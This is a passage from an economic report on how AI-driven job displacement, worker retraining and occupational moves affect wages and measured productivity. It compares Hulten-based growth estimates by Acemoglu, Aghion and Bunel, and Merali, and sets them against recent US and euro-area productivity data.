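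The number of new tasks matters only relative to the number lost. Acemoglu and Restrepo, whose estimates Korinek and colleagues use, found that new tasks in the United States roughly kept pace with automated ones from 1947 to 1987, but replaced only about half of them from 1987 to 2017. The modest scenario therefore continues the recent pattern, and none of the three scenarios includes a return to the earlier one.

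Esposito and Zhang propose tracking this with a net reinstatement ratio:

paid hours in new activities / paid hours displaced from existing work

If AI removes 100,000 hours of support work and new activities use 60,000 paid hours, the ratio of new to lost work is 0.6. The lost hours are hard to measure because nobody can observe how much work people would have done without AI. A rough estimate of the ratio for 1990 to 2018 is 2.92 if only occupations that shrank count as losing work, and 1.09 if occupations that grew more slowly than total employment also count. Neither estimate separates losses caused by technology from other losses.

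### When retraining can't keep up

In Levy Yeyati's model, AI eventually automates 35% of work however fast it spreads. Only the speed changes. Displaced workers need instructors, training places and advice before they can start new jobs, and the supply of these is limited. The number who complete the move each year is

M = Z × (1 − e^(−1.26 × U/Z))

where U is the number of people still trying to move and Z is the most that the system can handle in a year. With almost nobody waiting, the move takes about nine and a half months on average. Suppose the system can handle 2.6% of the workforce a year. If 1% of the workforce is waiting, the average rises to about 12 months, and if 5% is waiting, to about 25 months.

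Long waits lead some people to stop looking for work. In Levy Yeyati's model, 8% of displaced workers leave the labour force for good if AI use takes 14.6 years to grow from 10% to 90% of its final level, and 26% do if it takes 4.4 years. With half the capacity, the shares are 24% and 45%. Levy Yeyati chose the model's settings to match the 8% figure, which comes from a survey of displaced workers.

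Each displaced worker also lengthens the wait for others. At the peak of the slower transition, one more displaced worker costs the others the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings, in addition to the 1.22 years lost from that worker's own move. Employers deciding when to automate have no reason to consider the cost to other firms' former staff, so they may adopt AI faster than is best for the economy.

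Faster adoption also brings the benefits of AI sooner. Levy Yeyati estimates that the faster transition is worthwhile if AI's remaining gain in labour productivity is at least 7.2%, or at least 12.0% if time outside work is assumed to have no value. The 7.2% threshold falls to 3.8% if AI eventually automates 25% of work and rises to 9.9% if it automates 45%.

Nobody has measured how quickly the economy can move people into new work. Levy Yeyati's main value for this rate is an assumption, equal to the peak rate of displacement in the slower transition. Programmes under the US Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act trained only 37,119 displaced workers in the 2024 programme year, but formal training is just one way into new work.

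Levy Yeyati also makes different assumptions from Korinek and colleagues about the work that displaced people move into. In Levy Yeyati's model, automation doesn't increase demand for that work, so newcomers push its wages down. In Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios for 2030, demand for it grows as the economy gets richer, so wages rise. Displaced office workers would find it much easier to move if higher incomes led people to spend more on care, construction and other work that AI can't do.

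### How wage losses spread between occupations

Workers who leave a shrinking occupation limit the fall in pay for those who stay, but they also compete with people in the occupations they join. Carpena and Galle (2026), in *The Labor Market Impact of Occupation-Specific Technical Change*, model these effects across nine broad occupations. In a simplified version, if AI lowers an occupation's costs by 1% relative to another's, its relative pay falls by

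(σ − ψ) / (σ + κ − 1) per cent

σ measures how easily AI replaces workers, ψ is the elasticity of demand for an occupation's output, and κ measures how readily workers change occupation. Pay rises if ψ is larger than σ, because the extra demand then outweighs the labour that AI replaces.

Carpena and Galle estimated mobility from changes in pay and occupations between 2000 and 2007. For moves between routine and non-routine occupations, the elasticity was 5.4 for workers under 33, 3.0 for those aged 33 to 46, and 1.4 for those over 46. The estimates for the two younger groups are imprecise.

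For administrative work, σ is set at 2.1 and ψ at 1.34. If AI lowers the relative cost of that work by 10%, relative pay falls by about 1.2% when κ is 5.4 and by about 3.0% when it is 1.4, since a lower κ means fewer workers leave the occupation. Pay would therefore fall more in an occupation full of older workers, who are less likely to leave.

Carpena and Galle simulated the effect of language models using an experiment in which consultants with GPT-4 worked 25% faster, scaling that gain by each occupation's exposure. In their simulation, real wages rise in all nine occupations, by between about 3.5% for scientific technicians and 4.8% for mechanics and transport workers. The wage gains are this similar because many workers change occupations. The technicians' share of employment falls by 2.5%, while that of mechanics and transport workers grows by almost 1.5%.

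These results assume that people find new work without becoming unemployed. In an extended version that includes unemployment, total real income rises by 8.7%, and a higher employment rate accounts for about 30% of that gain. Both versions compare the economy before and after the change, so they show where workers might end up but not how long the move would take.

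## Does the whole economy become more productive as workers move?

The economy produces more if displaced workers find new jobs, and the gain is larger if those jobs are productive. But official productivity figures can rise even if the workers stay unemployed. American productivity has grown faster since 2019 than in the decade before, and AI probably explains only a small part of the increase so far.

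### When four workers lose their jobs

In a hypothetical economy of 100 workers, 20 do office work and produce 150 units each, and 80 do other work and produce 100 each, so total output is 11,000 and the average is 110. These figures are at constant prices, so office work doesn't count for less if it gets cheaper. AI then raises office workers' productivity by 25%, to 187.5 units each. If customers want no more office work than before, 16 people can produce the same 3,000 units and the other four lose their jobs.

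Economists split growth in average productivity into gains inside each sector and the effect of workers moving between sectors. Write s_i for the share of employed people who work in sector i, and p_i for output per worker there. The change in the average is

ΔP = Σ s̄_i × Δp_i + Σ p̄_i × Δs_i

where a bar means the average of the values before and after. The first sum is the within-sector effect and the second is the between-sector effect.

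Suppose the four find other work worth 100 each. Office work's share of employment falls from 20% to 16%, so the within-sector effect is 0.18 × 37.5, or about 6.8. The between-sector effect is 0.04 × (100 − 168.75), or about −2.8, because the four have moved to less productive work. Together, the two effects raise average output by 4, from 110 to 114. The table compares this with two worse outcomes, treating the jobs worth 60 as a third sector.

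| What the four do next | Total output | Change in total output | Within-sector effect | Between-sector effect | Change in output per employed worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work worth 100 each | 11,400 | +3.6% | +6.8 | −2.8 | +4.0 (3.6%) |
| Work worth 60 each | 11,240 | +2.2% | +6.8 | −4.4 | +2.4 (2.2%) |
| No work | 11,000 | 0% | +6.9 | −2.3 | +4.6 (4.2%) |

Output per employed worker grows most in the last row, where the country produces nothing extra. Any new job worth less than about 114.6 adds to output but pulls the average below what it would be if the four stayed unemployed. A government that got all four into jobs worth 60 would report slower productivity growth than one that left them unemployed. Measured productivity can therefore rise even if displaced workers haven't found good jobs, or any jobs, so readers need to consider it together with total output and employment.

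The between-sector effect is negative here because workers left office work, the more productive sector. It was positive in many countries when people moved from farms to factories.

### When workers move to slow-growing services

In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol pointed out that workers changing industries can also slow later growth. A string quartet needs as many players and as much time to perform a piece as it did two centuries ago, while a factory worker now produces many times more. Musicians' pay has to rise anyway, or they would take other jobs, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. If people keep buying services like concerts, teaching and care, those services take a growing share of spending and workers. Average productivity growth then falls even if every industry keeps improving at its old rate.

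Suppose half of spending goes to industries where productivity grows by 4% a year and half to industries where it grows by 0.5%. Average productivity growth is then about 2.25%. If the slow industries' share rises to 70%, it falls to about 1.55%. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2008 that shifts of this kind had lowered American productivity growth by roughly half a percentage point a year in the second half of the twentieth century.

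AI could repeat this pattern if displaced office workers move into care and construction, where productivity has grown slowly. But it could also speed up productivity growth in services that used to improve slowly, such as legal advice and customer support. The economists Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 5 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. In their model, a firm hands a task to a machine when the machine and a worker cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity, and the gain comes later as the machine improves. Employers could therefore displace workers some time before the economy benefits much.

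### Adding up the savings

Most forecasts of AI's effect on the economy rely on Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. To a first approximation,

aggregate gain = share of costs affected × cost saving

In the example, office work makes up 27% of the economy (3,000 of 11,000), and AI lets 16 people do the work of 20, a saving of 20%. The theorem gives a gain of about 5.5%, compared with 3.6% in the best row of the table. The theorem's figure is higher because it assumes the freed workers will be as productive elsewhere as they were before, at 150 each. If they produce 100 each, the economy gets two-thirds of the predicted gain. If they produce 60, it gets 40%, and if they don't work, it gets none.

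This matters for AI because displaced workers often move to worse-paid jobs. If the laid-off Pennsylvania workers' output fell as much as their pay, about 25%, the economy lost a quarter of the benefit of redeploying them. The loss may have been smaller, since some had earned more than other firms paid for the same work.

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu applied the theorem to AI in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) and estimated that it would raise TFP by no more than 0.66% over ten years. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator, lists the four inputs:

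20% × 23% × 27% × 53.5% = 0.66%

Tasks exposed to AI account for 20% of GDP. Employers would find it profitable to automate 23% of those tasks within ten years. AI would cut labour costs on them by 27%, and labour accounts for 53.5% of the value of the exposed work. An early version of the paper also allowed for tasks that are hard for AI to learn, which lowered its estimate from 0.71% to 0.55%, according to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025).

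The first two inputs imply that AI would affect 4.6% of GDP by 2034. American workers already use generative AI for about 5% of their work hours and report that it saves them 1.4% to 2.2% of their total hours. If all the saved time had gone into extra output, TFP would already be roughly 0.7% to 1.2% higher, which is more than the 0.66% Acemoglu expected in ten years. The comparison is rough, because hours of use aren't the same as a share of GDP and workers seem to have kept some of the saved time as leisure. But it suggests 0.66% is too low to be an upper limit.

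The 23% is the input most open to doubt. It comes from research on computer vision, where an employer may have to pay for a custom system to inspect its own products. A chatbot subscription costs far less, so more language tasks are probably worth automating. A later revision of *The Tragedy of Productivity* describes an October 2026 interview in which Acemoglu acknowledged that AI agents had arrived faster than expected but said firms were still slow to use them in production.

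### What later estimates change

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used Acemoglu's formula and got a result about ten times larger. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, used newer models and got one about thirty times larger.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Merali |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks, share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 19.9% |
| Share of those tasks profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | No discount |
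| Saving or productivity gain on each task | 27% | 40% | 175% |
| Labour's share | 53.5% | 57% | 57% |
| Gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 19.9% |

Aghion and Bunel raised every input. They raised the share of exposed tasks the most, by a factor of three, followed by the share that is profitable to automate, by a factor of 2.2. Korinek and colleagues' scenarios for 2030 use a similar formula and range from 0.7% to 13.4% over six years.

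Merali's estimate comes from an experiment with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Each did a task from their profession, either alone or with one of 13 language models. Tasks took about 26 minutes on average and paid a fixed $15, plus a bonus for good work. People with AI earned 81% more base pay per minute, mainly because they finished sooner. People with newer models were faster still, and each year of progress in the models cut the time by another 8%. Merali assumed that this would continue and took the gain after five years as the average for the decade:

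1.813 / 0.92⁵ − 1 = 175%

The estimate leaves out Acemoglu's discount for tasks that aren't yet profitable to automate. Merali argues that automation will be profitable because running a model costs almost nothing compared with a professional's salary. That is a fair point about computing costs, but employers also have to check the output and reorganise the work around it. Applying Acemoglu's discount, which keeps only 23% of the gain, would lower the estimate from 19.9% to about 4.6%.

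A bigger problem is that 175% is a productivity gain, while Hulten's theorem uses the cost saving, which can't exceed 100%. Someone who becomes 2.75 times as productive needs about 64% less time for the same task. With 64% in the formula, the gain over ten years is about 7.2%, or 1.7% with Acemoglu's discount. The theorem is only reliable for small changes, so neither figure is exact. If people bought much more of the cheaper work, the gain would be larger.

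The experiment may also understate what AI can do now. Participants used basic chatbots with little access to other software, and the benefit on tasks that required several tools was small and not statistically significant. Agents released since then can operate those tools themselves. The results on analytical tasks are less encouraging for firms that keep people in charge of every task. People who used the best models made the answers worse by changing them and scored only about 4.3 out of 7, while the models working alone scored between 5 and 6.

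Researchers who use other methods mostly expect AI to add between a quarter of a point and a little over one point to annual growth. *Miracle or Myth?*, an OECD paper, models how savings in one industry reach others that buy from it. It estimates that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points to annual TFP growth and 0.4 to 0.9 points to annual labour productivity growth. The second range is higher because it includes the effect of extra investment. Aghion and Bunel also compared AI with earlier technological revolutions, which suggested an extra 0.8 to 1.3 points a year.

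Anthropic calculated that current AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth, based on its Claude model's own estimates of how much time it saved people. The Decoder reports that the company later cut this figure by about half after accounting for tasks at which Claude failed. So large a cut is a good reason to be careful with figures based only on time saved.

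The formula covers existing tasks that get cheaper, so it leaves out new products and faster research. It also describes a one-time rise in productivity, after which growth returns to its old rate. Baily, Byrne and colleagues argue that generative AI may do more than this because it is also a tool for inventing things. But they expect its contribution to growth to depend on how quickly firms build it into their work, which took a long time with earlier technologies.

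### American and European productivity

On 8 December 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) raised its first estimate of third-quarter growth in American output per hour from an annual rate of 3.6% to 4.9%. That was the fastest quarter since 2020, but quarterly figures vary a lot, so the longer comparisons in the table are more useful. They cover the nonfarm business sector, which excludes farms and government.

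| Period | Annual growth in output per hour |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
| Late 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Since early 1947 | 2.2% |

Productivity has clearly grown faster in the 2020s than in the previous business cycle, but only at about its average rate since 1947. The slow growth of the 2010s therefore looks at least as unusual as the faster growth since then.

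Over the latest year, output rose by 2.6% and hours worked by 0.2%. That is closer to the first two rows of the earlier example than to the third, in which output doesn't rise. Even so, some displaced people may be out of work while other parts of the economy grow. *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (Mutikani, 2026) suggests that productivity could explain why employers added only 63,000 jobs a month in the third quarter despite strong growth. The link is partly arithmetic, because productivity rises whenever output grows faster than hours, whatever the reason employers aren't hiring.

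Revisions can also raise or lower measured productivity growth even when output stays the same. In early 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its figures for hours worked in 2024 and 2025 and left output unchanged. Together with growth in the fourth quarter, this raised average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year.

Workers received 52.7% of output in the third quarter, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. The decline is consistent with AI replacing labour, but it began years before generative AI existed.

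The European Central Bank calculated that output per hour rose by 0.9% in the euro area between late 2019 and mid-2024, compared with 6.7% in the United States. Both regions had access to the same AI tools for the last year and a half of that period, so the tools alone can't explain the gap. The economist Jonathan Haskel expects AI to widen it. According to the Canadian research institute MS2Discovery, Haskel's central estimate is that AI will add up to 1 percentage point a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe, based on how much each has invested in software, research and data.

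### How much of the American acceleration is due to AI

If American productivity had kept growing at its 2007–2019 rate, it would be about 5% lower than it is now. If workers had turned all the time they say AI saves them into output, that could account for between a quarter and two-fifths of the difference. The actual contribution from their use of AI is probably well below this, because much of the saved time went to leisure or couldn't raise output due to a bottleneck elsewhere in the firm. Chatbots and other systems that work without an employee would add something, but nobody has measured how much.

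The timing also limits how much of the recent productivity improvement AI can explain. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), Federal Reserve economists conclude that AI has had a small effect on national productivity and that the improvement mostly began before generative AI spread. They finished most of their analysis in June 2026, before the strong third quarter. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the think tank CSIS, reaches a similar view because the pattern across industries is hard to explain by the spread of a new technology.

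Others think the gains have started to appear. The economist Alex Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, changed position in March 2026 after the government revised its figures upwards. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports an argument that American firms are now entering the later phase of a "J-curve". On this account, firms first spend time and money reorganising around a new technology, which lowers their measured productivity, and get the benefits later.

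The J-curve is plausible but hard to test while it is happening, because it predicts that productivity will be weak at first and strong later, but not when it will pick up. Researchers at the San Francisco Fed compare the present with the mid-1990s, when the internet's effect on productivity was not yet visible. They say an AI boom may "only become clear in retrospect", Fortune (2026) reports. The downward revision to hours is a particular reason for caution about Imas's evidence, because it raised measured productivity without showing that anyone had produced more.

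Spending on AI can also raise output before AI makes anyone more productive. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate how the data centre boom had affected the economy. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but it had raised GDP by only about 0.3% because companies imported most of the equipment. The rise in share prices that came with the boom also made people wealthier and more willing to spend. Together, the data centre spending and higher share prices raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

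Those estimates cover only demand, not any productivity gains from using AI or the new equipment. Furman sees signs of such gains but calls them "debatable and not large". Extra demand can still raise measured productivity for a while. If GDP is 0.6% higher and lower unemployment has raised employment by about 0.3%, output per worker is up to 0.3% higher, because firms are getting more out of the staff they have. That gain would disappear if demand fell back. In the model, an end to the boom would reduce growth by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second.

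The boom may also be holding back productivity elsewhere. Lael Brainard (2025), a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, argues that AI companies' demand for capital raises borrowing costs and crowds out investment in other industries. Furman's figures are consistent with this. Private investment outside data centres, computers and communications equipment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Factory construction fell by 22% in a year, although the end of an earlier building boom could also explain the drop.

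Average productivity could also rise because of a change in who is working. Young people usually produce less than experienced colleagues, so the average rises when firms hire fewer of them. The effect is probably tiny. Suppose people aged 22 to 25 make up 8% of workers and produce 60% as much as everyone else. If their share fell to 7.5%, average productivity would rise by about 0.2% in total. In the payroll data, the number of young workers fell by only 2% between late 2022 and mid-2026, so the actual rise was probably even smaller.

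It isn't certain that firms using AI employ fewer young people overall. Highfill and Samuels (2026) compared American industries in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*. In their main model, AI was associated with higher productivity and a shift towards younger, less educated workers. Industry data can't show whether those young people have the jobs that graduates used to get. If the graduates are unemployed, they are missing from the productivity figures, like the four office workers who never found new jobs.
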